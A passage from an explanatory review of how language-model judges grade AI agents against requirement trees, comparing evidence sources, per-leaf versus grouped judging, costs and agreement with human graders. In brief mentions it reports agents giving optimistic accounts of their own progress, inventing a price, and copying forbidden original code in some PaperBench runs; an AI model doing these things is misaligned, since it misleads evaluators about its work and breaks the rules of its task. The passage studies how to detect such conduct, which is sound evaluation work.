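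One clear piece of evidence is often enough to pass a leaf that requires something to have happened. If a leaf requires that something did not happen, the judge has to check the whole record, and even a search by name could miss an action recorded under a different name. Missing evidence then produces a false pass, whereas in PaperBench it usually produces a false fail.

A judge that stops looking once it finds the right action can also miss a later step that reversed it. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, the judge receives the agent's full action history for every requirement, shortened to one line per step. The judge's instructions specifically mention later steps that undo earlier ones. The short lines make room for the whole history but leave out details that some requirements might need.

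### Checking claims against the pages they cite

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 web search tasks in which the agent must give an answer and cite its sources. The answer is usually short enough to read in full, but most of the evidence is on web pages outside the submission.

Each task has its own grading script, written in Python, which contains the requirement tree and the steps for checking each leaf. A language model writes the first version and debugs it, and people then correct it in two rounds, including a trial on real answers from several systems. The script uses two components, both based on OpenAI's o4-mini:

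- The **Extractor** turns the answer into structured data, such as product names, prices and web addresses. It may take only what the answer explicitly contains, and it leaves a field empty if the information is missing.
- The **Verifier** judges one statement at a time. For a simple statement, such as whether two names match, it needs only the answer and some common sense. For a statement with a source, it receives the text of the cited page and a screenshot, and decides whether the page supports the statement. If the page is irrelevant or unavailable, the statement fails.

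Suppose an agent recommends a wardrobe and gives its price with a link to the shop. The Extractor extracts the name, the price and the link. The Verifier can then check that the price is within the user's budget and that the shop's page shows the same price. An agent that invents a low price would pass the budget check but fail the check against the page.

Prices change, so the evaluators save the text and a screenshot of every cited page before grading. When a website blocks automated visits, a person opens the page and replaces the faulty copy.

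Saved copies can omit evidence too. The researchers compared 720 of the judge's verdicts with those of a human evaluator and found seven errors by the judge. Four occurred because the saved copy left out a collapsed section of the page that contained the relevant text. The method also assumes that cited pages are accurate and that one page is enough to support each statement. A false claim will pass if the cited page contains the same mistake.

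### Opening files in their original form

PaperBench and DevAI collect evidence through a fixed sequence of steps. By late 2026, stronger models made it practical to give the judge a computer and let it decide what to open. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared four judging systems that differ in the evidence they use:

- AutoRubric reads the whole trajectory but can't open the finished files.
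- Archipelago reads a list of the files that changed and the text extracted from them.
- An implementation of Zhuge and colleagues' judge locates and reads files in a fixed workflow.
- Gandalf, the researchers' own system, is an agent that opens files and runs checks in the same environment that the graded agent used. It works on a temporary copy and can't alter the original.

The main test used 2,464 requirements from 24 investment-banking tasks, in which agents produce files such as spreadsheets and presentations. With an inexpensive model, Gandalf had an F1 of 0.864 for detecting unmet requirements, at one-fifth the cost of the best other system, which scored 0.852. Gandalf also came first on a separate set of personal-productivity tasks, with 0.955 against 0.934. It also receives written guidance about the field, so its access to the files may not explain its whole advantage.

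The ranking of the other systems is more informative about evidence. Archipelago came close to Gandalf on the banking tasks but fell behind on the productivity tasks, while AutoRubric did the opposite. This is probably because the banking requirements mostly concern the contents of documents, whereas many productivity tasks consist of actions, such as sending an email, that appear in the trajectory.

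Text extracted from a file can also lack the property being judged. A spreadsheet cell with a working formula and a cell with a typed-in number may look identical as text, but only the formula will update when the inputs change. Dücker and colleagues sorted the banking requirements into nine kinds of check, six of which can depend on details that are lost when software turns a file into text or an image.

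### Matching the evidence to the requirement

The choice of evidence can usually start from what the leaf asks. The table uses examples from this and earlier sections.

| What the leaf asks | Evidence that can settle it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What a finished file contains | The file in its original format | Do the images have 1080p resolution? |
| How the code does something | Source code and configuration files | Does the encoder sort the reward into 32 bins? |
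| Whether an outside system has changed | The final state of that system | Does the flight reservation exist? |
| Whether a source supports a statement | A saved copy of the cited page | Does the shop's page show this price? |
| What the agent did or avoided while working | The full trajectory | Did the agent check the images for the hidden word? |
| Whether the code produces a result | A clean rerun, with its log, its outputs and the source code | Does removing the frequency prior lower the F1 scores? |

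If the agent's outputs are enough to decide whether a leaf is satisfied, they are usually the best evidence to give the judge. For example, checking an image's resolution requires only the image. Outputs are also shorter than a trajectory and don't include the agent's optimistic comments on its own progress.

Logs are necessary when the requirement concerns the agent's conduct. PaperBench, for example, forbids agents to use the original authors' code, but an agent that has copied it may submit files that look ordinary. Starace and colleagues therefore use an ordinary program to search the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and a person reviews any matches. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs. The program is cheaper than a judge and doesn't stop after a handful of steps.

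A rerun is worthwhile when the origin of a result matters. The trajectory may show that an experiment ran on the agent's machine, but the code could depend on a package or file that exists only there. A rerun would repeat actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or booking a flight, so for those the evaluator has to rely on the final state and the logs. When an experiment is too expensive to run twice, the evaluator can ask for detailed logs, though these are weaker evidence than a rerun.

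A leaf that isn't atomic may need different evidence for each of its parts. If a leaf requires both training for 100 epochs and matching the paper's accuracy, the judge needs the code to check the first and the output of a rerun to check the second, and it could easily receive only one of them.

For some requirements, no available evidence is enough. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the requirements in their source material as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including a type that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date or a source. Writers can catch such requirements by noting the intended evidence next to each leaf before any agent starts work, while they can still record a trajectory or save a web page.

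## Judging the leaves separately, with context, or in groups

Once the evidence is ready, the evaluator decides how much of the tree to include in each call (one request to the model and its reply). The judge can grade each leaf in a separate call, with or without other requirements for context, or grade a whole branch at once. PaperBench uses separate calls, which is expensive because the judge rereads much of the same material hundreds of times.

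The usual reason for separate calls is to stop one judgement from influencing another. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework that makes one call per criterion by default. A model that judges several criteria together may confuse them, or let a good impression on one raise its verdict on another (the halo effect). For instance, tidy, well-documented code could make a judge too generous about whether the experiments ran.

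### One verdict in PaperBench

SimpleJudge follows the same procedure for every leaf. For the FRE leaf about sorting the reward into 32 bins, the prompt contains these parts in order:

1. general instructions, including to treat the paper as the standard for a correct replication
2. the text of the paper
3. the addendum that the agent received and, if there is one, the addendum written only for the judge
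4. the files selected for this leaf, followed by the reproduce.sh script
5. some of the requirements that come before this leaf in the tree, with a warning not to grade them
6. the leaf itself, its type, and the question for that type, which here is whether the source code contains a correct implementation

For Execution and Result Match leaves, the log of the rerun follows the script.

The judge has to answer in three parts. It first describes what a submission should contain to meet the requirement, which here would be code that sorts the reward into bins as the leaf specifies. It then goes through the files, names the ones it is discussing and compares them with that description. Finally, it gives a score of 0 or 1 and explains why. Writing the description first probably makes the judge less likely to accept whatever the agent wrote.

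The instructions also require the judge to give a score of 0 or 1 every time. The judge can express uncertainty in its explanation, but only the score enters the calculation, so an uncertain pass counts as much as a confident one.

Because the reply is ordinary text, a second model (GPT-4o) converts it into data. It extracts the score and a short summary of the reasoning, and records whether the reply contained a valid score. Without that check, a program could count a garbled reply as a fail.

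Starace and colleagues describe the fifth part of the prompt as the full rubric in the main text, but in the appendix they list only the leaf's direct ancestors and the siblings before it. The prompt they print matches the appendix, since it introduces this part as "some of the preceding criteria". For the FRE leaf, the ancestors are the encoder, the encoder-decoder network, the model architecture, the methods node and the root. The difference matters most for large trees. The largest has 2,551 nodes, 1,963 of them leaves, and including every node in each leaf's prompt would use a lot of context.

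SimpleJudge includes earlier requirements in each call but not earlier verdicts, which avoids the chains of errors that Zhuge and colleagues saw with DevAI's memory module. This also lets the evaluator run the calls in any order or all at once.

### Does the rest of the tree help?

Qian and colleagues tested whether a judge does better when it can use the tree. They started from questions with expert-written criteria, which they had grouped into trees by hand. For each question, they prepared a response that met every criterion, then made small edits that broke particular criteria, so they knew which leaves should fail. Some edits broke a single leaf, some several leaves in the same branch, and others leaves in different branches.

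Two judge models then looked for the broken leaves in three ways:

- FLAT: the judge decides each leaf without seeing the tree.
- TREE: the judge works from the top down. It first picks the branches that might contain a broken leaf, and then judges only the leaves in those branches.
- PATH: the judge decides every leaf, and each leaf comes with the chain of broader requirements that leads to it from the root.

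The judge's answer for a response counted as correct only if it found all the broken leaves and no others.

| Judge | Broken leaves | FLAT | TREE | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | One | 26.84% | 26.78% | 30.77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | Several in one branch | 11.67% | 10.73% | 12.21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA | In different branches | 23.92% | 16.44% | 28.18% |
| Llama3.1-405B-Instruct | One | 33.91% | 32.35% | 37.25% |
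| Llama3.1-405B-Instruct | Several in one branch | 14.17% | 13.73% | 16.46% |
| Llama3.1-405B-Instruct | In different branches | 40.60% | 38.45% | 41.94% |

The percentages are low partly because the measure is strict. A judge that gets each of 15 leaves right 92% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 15 right only 29% of the time. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. PATH did best in all six comparisons, beating FLAT by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. TREE did worse than FLAT in all six, sometimes by a tiny margin.

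TREE's weakness is that one wrong decision near the top can pass many failed leaves, because the judge never checks the leaves below a branch it considers fine. In the invented tree from the first section, the agent failed 8 of the 16 leaves for running the experiments. If the judge wrongly passed this branch, all 16 would pass, and the overall score would rise from 45.8% to 54.2%. If it judged the leaves separately, it would have to make eight mistakes to get the same result.

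The problem grows when the faults are in different branches, because the judge has to pick every faulty branch. If it recognises each one 90% of the time, it will pick all three in a set of three only 73% of the time. Both judges lost the most from TREE on these responses, and the DeepSeek judge lost 7.5 points.

Working from the top down saves model calls, and it is safe when a simple fact settles the whole branch. In PaperBench, for example, a missing reproduce.sh fails all Execution and Result Match leaves, and an ordinary program can check whether the file exists.

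SimpleJudge's prompt resembles PATH because it includes the leaf's ancestors, so the experiment gives some support to SimpleJudge's design. The gain may be smaller in PaperBench, where many leaves already repeat their context. The leaf about the 32 bins, for example, names the FRE encoder network. A leaf that says only "The code trains the classifier for 100 epochs" would gain more from its path, because the paper might use several classifiers. Qian and colleagues also worked with single written responses and did not test the preceding siblings that SimpleJudge includes. Siblings could help show where a leaf's scope ends. If a separate leaf covers the classifier's evaluation, the judge has no reason to fail the training leaf for a missing evaluation.

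### Grading whole branches at once

Starace and colleagues also tried grading with fewer, larger requirements. They chose a depth in the tree and merged each branch below it into a single requirement by joining the texts of all the requirements in the branch. The judge then gave each branch a score anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of passing or failing each leaf.

The researchers report the result for one submission, an attempt to replicate a reinforcement-learning paper whose tree has 361 leaves. Collapsing everything below depth 3 cut the cost of grading tenfold, and the overall score stayed close to the full tree's. They call the result preliminary and also saw cases where the method worked badly.

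Similar overall scores are fairly weak evidence that the two methods agree, because a judge that is too generous on one branch and too harsh on another can still give the right total. With the full tree, the evaluator could find these errors by comparing the leaf verdicts, but a collapsed branch has no leaf verdicts to compare.

Collapsing a branch also lets the judge set the weights inside it. In the invented tree, the four method leaves have equal weight, so an agent that passes three of them scores 0.75 on that node. A judge grading the node as a whole might consider the missing part minor and give the node 0.9. The overall score would then be 53.3% instead of 45.8%, even though the judge misread no code.

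Starace and colleagues nevertheless expect better models to make it possible to grade branches instead of leaves, which fits their view that a more reliable judge doesn't need requirements split as finely. If they are right, stronger models should gain less than weaker ones from separate questions. A 2026 comparison from RAND, an American research institute, provides some evidence on this.

### RAND's case for a single rubric

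Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of grading with a language model. The simplest, called *single rubric*, puts the task, the response and the whole scoring guide into one prompt and asks for one score. Two of the others split the judgement:

- *Criteria decomposition* turns a general scoring guide into a small tree. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the criteria, and an algorithm chose the weights that worked best on artificial examples, which language models had written and scored.
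- *List of items* takes a guide that already consists of separate points, asks about each one in its own call, and adds up the passes.

The remaining two methods used models to rewrite the prompt, and neither improved on the single rubric consistently.

The researchers tested five models on four tasks for which they had human scores: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 logs of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software interface. They used criteria decomposition for the essays and the responses to harmful requests, and the list of items for the biology answers and the agent logs. The table shows the average distance from the human score on a common scale, where lower is better. Each cell lists the result for the single rubric first and the split method second.

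| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% / 18.0% | 13.3% / 38.7% | 26.3% / 15.5% | 6.0% / 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% / 16.7% | 14.6% / 25.1% | 17.5% / 14.8% | 10.5% / 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% / 14.2% | 11.4% / 21.8% | 15.2% / 13.6% | 4.1% / 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% / 15.5% | 10.5% / 19.6% | 13.1% / 14.6% | 4.5% / 7.6% |
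| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% / 13.6% | 9.8% / 23.5% | 12.0% / 14.4% | 3.8% / 8.6% |

Splitting gave a larger error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying the list of items only with smaller models or long lists of criteria.

Their most prominent figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, comes from comparing the single rubric on the stronger models with the single rubric on weaker ones (GPT-4.1 nano and an older model trained for grading), so it does not measure the effect of splitting. The table is better evidence on splitting, although many of its differences are small compared with their margins of error.

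The results for harmful requests are weak evidence about requirement trees, although they look the worst for splitting. Three people each decided whether a model had carried out the harmful request, and the human score was the number who thought it had. This is close to a single yes-or-no question, and it is not obvious why nine smaller questions written by a model would predict the answer better. The human graders also gave each essay a single overall mark, so a judge using the single rubric was doing the same task as they were. Dev and colleagues also suspect that the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely. In PaperBench, by contrast, people write the leaves, and the human graders use the same leaves as the judge.

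The biology answers are a fairer test because the experts had scored them point by point, with between 1 and 22 points per question. The results fit the prediction of Starace and colleagues. Judging each point separately reduced the error of the three smaller models, while the two larger ones did slightly better with all the points in one prompt. The list method's error also tended to fall as the lists got longer, but each of the longest lengths came from only one question. With 48 answers in total, the pattern could easily be partly chance.

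The agent logs most resemble the work that requirement trees usually grade, because they can run to tens of thousands of tokens. All five models, including the small ones, did better with the single rubric, so the pattern from the biology answers did not reappear. The errors were small with both methods. On this task's six-point scale, GPT-4.1 was off by about a quarter of a point with the single rubric and half a point with the list.

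This is a reason not to assume that splitting always makes a judge more accurate, but the results probably don't carry over directly to PaperBench. A guide to a six-point scale fits easily into one prompt with the log, whereas an average PaperBench tree has over 400 leaves, and the submission often doesn't fit. To grade every leaf in one call, the evaluator would have to leave out some of the files and use the same selection for every requirement. Separate calls let the judge read different files for different leaves. The study of research replication in the first section also points the other way, since the judge with a rubric for each task agreed better with people than the judge with one general prompt.

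Dev and colleagues also measured only the final score. A single rubric can get that score right without showing which requirements the agent failed. They didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all five judges were old by late 2026. Starace and colleagues' prediction about stronger models therefore remains largely untested.

Splitting a judgment into separate criteria can also work poorly when the evaluator wants to predict people's preferences. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues studied judges that predict which of two pieces of code a person will prefer. Scoring each piece separately against a list of criteria and comparing the totals could do worse than using one strong overall judge. People's preferences often involve trade-offs that depend on the task, such as how much extra complexity a feature is worth, and fixed criteria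 may not capture them. Judging whether a submission meets a stated requirement is a different task, and it doesn't need a second submission for comparison.

### What judging costs

The table combines the published costs for PaperBench and DevAI. The cost per verdict is roughly the published cost divided by the number of leaves in an average PaperBench tree or the number of requirements in DevAI.

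| Work graded | Grader | Total cost | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PaperBench submission | SimpleJudge with o3-mini | $66 | $0.16 |
| One PaperBench submission | SimpleJudge with o1 | $830 | $2.00 |
| One PaperBench submission | One expert, 12 hours at $100 an hour | $1,200 | $2.90 |
| One PaperBench Code-Dev submission | SimpleJudge with o3-mini | $10 | $0.05 |
| Three agents on all of DevAI | Agent judge | $30.58 | $0.03 |
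| Three agents on all of DevAI | Plain language-model judge | $29.63 | $0.03 |
| Three agents on all of DevAI | Three experts, 86.5 hours at $15 an hour | $1,297.50 | $1.18 |

The estimated costs of human grading depend heavily on assumptions about wages and hours. Zhuge and colleagues used a minimum wage of $15 an hour, which is too low to hire an expert in AI development. At the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assumed, the same work would cost $8,650. But their DevAI figure covers three people who graded everything and then debated their disagreements. One person grading alone would have needed about 19 hours, or $290 at the lower wage, but would have made more errors. The PaperBench estimate may also be too low, since Starace and colleagues write elsewhere that an expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission.

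A PaperBench verdict costs several times as much as a DevAI verdict, mostly because the judge reads so much for each one. SimpleJudge uses about 50 million input tokens per submission, or roughly 120,000 per leaf, and writes about 4,800 tokens per leaf. When the files don't fit into the context, the judge reads the paper twice for each leaf, once to rank the files and once to reach the verdict.

Much of this reading is repeated, and there are ways to make it cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch use *prompt caching*, in which the company running the model stores the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. This should work well for PaperBench, where the paper is near the start of every prompt. Caching would help less with the selected files, which differ between leaves.

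The agent still costs more to run than the judge. One 12-hour attempt at each of PaperBench's 20 papers cost about $8,000 with o1 as the agent, or $400 per paper. Grading all 20 attempts with o3-mini cost $1,320, about a sixth as much. An evaluator who wants to save money might do better to shorten the agent's runs than to use a weaker judge.

In a smaller study from early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade reports from three AI research assistants against 931 expert-written criteria. Gemini was five to six times cheaper, and both judges ranked the assistants in the same order, but their scores differed. OpenAI's assistant met 62.0% of the weighted criteria according to Claude and 77.1% according to Gemini. The cheaper judge may be good enough for finding the best system, but not for deciding whether a system has reached a fixed threshold.

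In another experiment, the two researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to score a small model's responses during training. Judging all the responses over 50 training steps cost about $12. The responses averaged around a thousand tokens or less, so the judge had far less to read than in PaperBench.

Evaluators can also use the savings to judge each leaf several times and take the majority verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with three and five repetitions on a set of chatbot conversations. Gemini's accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-nano's fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points. They ran each configuration only once, so some of this may be chance, but the extra calls improved accuracy little or not at all. Repeating a question can even out random errors, but it won't help if the judge misreads the requirement the same way every time.

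## Checking the judge against human graders

A judge can give a reason for every verdict and still get many verdicts wrong. To find out how often this happens, evaluators have people grade some of the same work and compare the verdicts. The comparison is difficult because people also disagree with each other. And when most requirements are unmet, a judge can match most of the human verdicts by marking every requirement unmet, without looking at the work.

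### From labelled leaves to a number

The evaluators choose a sample of submissions, which should resemble the work that the judge will grade later. Experts then grade the leaves using the same requirements as the judge, ideally without seeing its verdicts. If they disagree about a leaf, they can debate it until they agree, take a majority vote, or let another expert decide. The evaluators then count how often the judge's verdicts differ from the experts' settled verdicts, which serve as the reference.

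The invented tree from the first section can illustrate the usual measures. The agent passed 11 of the 21 leaves and scored 45.8%. Suppose human graders gave these verdicts and the judge disagrees on four of the leaves for running the experiments, passing two that the humans failed and failing two that they passed.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment rate | Share of leaves on which the judge and the humans give the same verdict | 17/21 = 81.0% |
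| Judge shift | Absolute difference between the judge's overall score and the humans' | 0 points |
| Precision | Of the leaves the judge passed, the share that the humans also passed | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Recall | Of the leaves the humans passed, the share that the judge also passed | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | (alignment − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.810 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.62 |

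Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if they assigned their passes at random. Here the humans and the judge each pass 11 of 21 leaves, so they would agree by chance on (11/21)² + (10/21)² = 50.1% of them. A kappa of 0 means the judge agrees with the humans no more often than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The judge shift is zero because the false passes and false fails cancel out, even though four of the verdicts are wrong.

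Precision, recall and F1 also depend on which verdict counts as positive. The table uses passes. If it used fails, all three would be 8/10 = 0.80. The difference is small here because passes and fails are almost equally common, but it can be large when one is rare.

### How much the DevAI graders disagreed

Zhuge and colleagues wanted to see how much ordinary graders would differ, so for the first round they gave DevAI's three human graders few instructions beyond a discussion of basic standards. This round took 58 hours. Two graders disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, depending on the pair and the developer agent.

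Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as overlooking an error message that revealed a small but serious bug. Others arose because a requirement was ambiguous and the graders interpreted it differently. The graders then spent another 28.5 hours debating their verdicts, presenting evidence and changing their minds, until they agreed on every requirement.

Without the debate, the judge's alignment rate would have depended heavily on the choice of grader. One of the three, cn9o, matched the consensus on only 78.15% of the verdicts for OpenHands. If cn9o had been the only grader, a judge that reproduced the consensus exactly would have had an alignment rate of 78.15%, and the researchers might have blamed the judge for the disagreements.

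The table shows how often each grader matched the consensus. The first row is for an imaginary judge that marks every requirement as failed, so its alignment rate is the share of requirements marked as failed in the consensus.

| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fail" | 77.87% | 55.20% | 57.11% |
| Plain judge, files only | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| Plain judge, with trajectory | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
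| Agent judge, files only | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
| Agent judge, with trajectory | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |
| Human 38bb | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.89% |
| Human 231a | 92.07% | 87.43% | 89.07% |
| Human cn9o | 83.33% | 76.23% | 78.15% |
| Average of the three humans | 89.34% | 84.88% | 85.70% |
| Majority vote of the three humans | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |

### What an always-fail judge would score

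The plain judge scored 84.15% on MetaGPT, but MetaGPT met only 22.13% of the requirements, so a judge that always said "fail" would have scored 77.87%. On OpenHands, the plain judge was only 3.3 percentage points better than always saying "fail". On MetaGPT, it was 9 points worse than always saying "fail" when it also received the agent's trajectories.

Zhuge and colleagues also report how many requirements each judge passed, so we can calculate whether its errors were mostly false fails or false passes. With files only, the plain judge passed 11.47% of the requirements for OpenHands, while the humans passed 42.89%. Since the judge's alignment rate was 60.38%, false fails must make up about 35.5% of all verdicts and false passes about 4.1%. The judge therefore recognised only about 17% of the requirements that OpenHands had met.

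Kappa, which can be calculated from the same figures, shows the difference between the two judges much more clearly. On OpenHands, with files only, it is 0.11 for the plain judge and 0.80 for the agent judge. The plain judge's alignment rate on MetaGPT (84.15%) is close to the agent judge's on GPT-Pilot (83.88%), but the kappas are 0.52 and 0.68, because it is much easier to agree by chance on MetaGPT, where nearly four-fifths of the requirements are unmet.

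Judge shift can be even more misleading. When the plain judge had the trajectories, it found that OpenHands had met 43.16% of the requirements, only 0.27 points from the human figure. The agent judge had the same judge shift with files only. But the plain judge got 29% of the individual verdicts wrong, compared with less than 10% for the agent judge.

### Does the agent judge beat a human grader?

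Zhuge and colleagues write that their judge agrees with the consensus more closely than the individual graders do, and that it could be more useful than an average grader working alone. The table supports the first claim only for OpenHands. There the judge agreed with the consensus more closely than all three graders did, but it led the best of them by only about half a percentage point, or two verdicts. On MetaGPT, it tied with one grader and did worse than another, even with the trajectories. On GPT-Pilot, it did worse than two of the three.

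The judge beat the average human grader for all three developer agents when it had the trajectories, which the human graders also had. With only the files, it fell below the average for MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot. The average is fairly easy to beat because cn9o's results pull it down.

The paper's text overstates the judge's alignment rate for OpenHands with the trajectory. It gives 92.07%, but the results table lists that figure for MetaGPT and 90.16% for OpenHands. The separate test of the judge's modules also gives 90.16% for OpenHands. The abstract of the 2025 conference version makes the more cautious claim that the judge is as reliable as the human baseline, which fits the table better.

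The three human graders were scored against a consensus that each had helped to form, and a grader who argued well could move it towards their own first verdicts. This probably raised the human alignment rates and put the judge at a slight disadvantage. A fairer test would compare the judge and a fourth human grader with a consensus that neither had influenced.

The researchers also treat the majority vote's close agreement with the consensus as a sign that the consensus is accurate. But when three people debate until they agree, they will often settle on what two of them thought at the start. The majority vote would then be close to the consensus even if all three shared a misunderstanding. The debate probably did correct many oversights, since graders had to show each other evidence, but the agreement between vote and consensus doesn't prove that it did.

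Zhuge and colleagues recommend that evaluators with only a few graders have them debate, since even the majority vote differed from the consensus on 5% to 6% of verdicts. As an alternative, they suggest a majority vote among more than five experts, which few projects could afford.

### PaperBench's test of its judge

Starace and colleagues built a separate benchmark, JudgeEval, to test judges for PaperBench. It consists of five partial replications, four of papers in PaperBench and one of a paper in its development set. They made the replications from scratch or by modifying the original authors' code, and graded every leaf by hand. They then ran SimpleJudge with five models and averaged the results over the papers.

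| Judge | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The researchers chose o3-mini for their main results because it was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They call it a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert.

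The overall F1 doesn't show the large difference between leaf types. For o3-mini, F1 was 0.94 on Result Match leaves but only 0.72 on Code Development leaves. This gap is plausible, because comparing a number in a results file with a number in the paper is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code implements a method correctly. PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version of the benchmark, is graded only on Code Development leaves, where the judge had the lower F1.

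Five replications are a small sample even if they contain many leaves, because verdicts on the same codebase are not independent. If the judge misinterprets one important file, it may get every leaf about that file wrong. A sixth replication in an unusual style could change the result noticeably.

The replications may also differ from what agents submit. In the benchmark's main experiment, the best agent scored 21% on average, so agents probably fail most leaves. Replications adapted from the original authors' code may pass many more, even though that code is often incomplete or buggy.

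The share of met requirements affects F1 even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge is wrong on 17% of met requirements and 17% of unmet ones. If the submission meets half of its requirements, the judge's F1 for passes is 0.83. If it meets only a fifth of them, there are more unmet requirements to pass by mistake, so precision falls to 0.55 and F1 to 0.66. Evaluators who want to know how SimpleJudge performs on weak submissions would need to label some weak submissions.

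### Reviewing only the disagreements

The 99% correctness rate in *Mind2Web 2* is the highest in this section, and it depends partly on how the researchers checked it. They sampled 15 tasks and took two answers to each, from two search systems, leaving out answers that had failed completely. One evaluator graded the 720 leaves. The evaluator had not worked on the judge but knew the tasks well from an earlier analysis of the systems' errors.

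The evaluator and the judge disagreed on 35 of 720 leaves, an alignment rate of 95.1%. An experienced developer of the judging scripts then reviewed those leaves with the evaluator. They decided that the evaluator had been wrong on 27 and that another disagreement arose because two cited sources gave different years. The judge was wrong on the remaining seven, so it made no error on 713 of the 720 leaves (99.03%).

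The review was reasonable, since checking hundreds of claims against web pages is tiring and a person could plausibly have made most of the mistakes. But nobody reviewed the 685 leaves on which the judge and the evaluator agreed, so a leaf counted as correct even if both had accepted the same misleading page. Such a review can only raise the judge's score, because it can overturn the judge's apparent errors but can't find new ones.

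This matters more if people and judges tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, they will rarely both be wrong about the same leaf, and the true rate is close to 99%. If both were wrong on 2% of the agreed leaves, there would be about 14 more errors and the rate would be 97.1%. It would help to review a random sample of the agreed leaves too, ideally with a reviewer who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge and has no stake in the outcome.

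The 95.1% figure is better for comparison with other studies, because most of them do not correct the human verdicts after seeing where the judge disagreed.

### Newer judges

Several studies from 2026 report better agreement with human graders than the early work on DevAI and PaperBench. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, tested the judge for MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which agents build financial models from scratch. The judge, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, checks criteria such as whether the row labels are clear. Experts graded 12 workbooks from four agents of varying ability, and the researchers compared these grades with 1,152 of the judge's verdicts. The judge's accuracy was 96.4% and its F1 score was 90.4%.

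In this study, "positive" means that the judge flagged a violation. The judge wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that workbooks met (the false-positive rate) and passed 11.1% of the criteria they violated (the false-negative rate), so it is lenient.

These rates imply that the workbooks violated about 19% of the criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion "satisfied" would have been right about 81% of the time. The choice of positive class can also greatly affect F1. If "satisfied" had been the positive class, the same verdicts would have given an F1 of about 98%.

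*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that must follow written professional procedures, with requirements for both the finished files and the way the agent worked. The judge, GPT-5.5, graded one agent's work on 50 tasks twice, and the researchers compared each run with human judgements on 941 verdicts. The judge disagreed with the humans on 3.6% of verdicts in the first run and 3.4% in the second, with kappas of 0.901 and 0.905.

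They also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single verdicts, because verdicts on the same task are related. The interval for the first kappa runs from 0.862 to 0.935. All the graded work came from Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest agent in the benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well the judge recognises the more frequent failures of weaker agents.

Despite this high agreement, the judge's results differed somewhat from the humans' on a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which the agent met every process requirement. That share was 20% in both the human grading and the judge's second run, but 26% in the judge's first run, a difference of three tasks.

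A third approach is to train a model for judging. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for PRDBench, a benchmark of 50 Python projects. A larger model graded submissions from 11 agents. The researchers kept only the grading runs whose score matched the human grader's, removed those that were too long or misused tools, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model, PRDJudge, on the remaining 911.

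PRDBench scores have three levels: 2 if the output is right, 1 if the program runs but the output is not fully right, and 0 if the program doesn't run. The table shows how often each model gave the same score as the human graders.

| Judge | Agents seen in training (513 items) | New agents (605 items) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 30B model before training | 70.52% | 55.46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.76% | 87.09% |
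| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.64% | 88.10% |
| PRDJudge | 91.75% | 92.69% |
| Human | 95.83% | 95.83% |

Training greatly improved the small model, and the improvement carried over to agents whose work it had not seen. However, the second test may have included projects from PRDJudge's training data, because the researchers chose it to test new agents, not new tasks. Judging is also easier in PRDBench than in PaperBench, because most items come with a command to run and a description of the expected output. When agents could choose their own interfaces and PRDJudge had to adapt the tests, Fu and colleagues could no longer tell an agent's mistakes from the judge's, so they advise against using that mode for benchmarking.

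Their labelling procedure is a good solution to the problem in *Mind2Web 2*. Two people scored each item independently, and an inspector resolved every disagreement. The inspector also checked a random 10% of the items on which the two agreed. This check can reveal mistakes that both graders made, unless the inspector makes them too.

### A good judge model in one setting can fail in another

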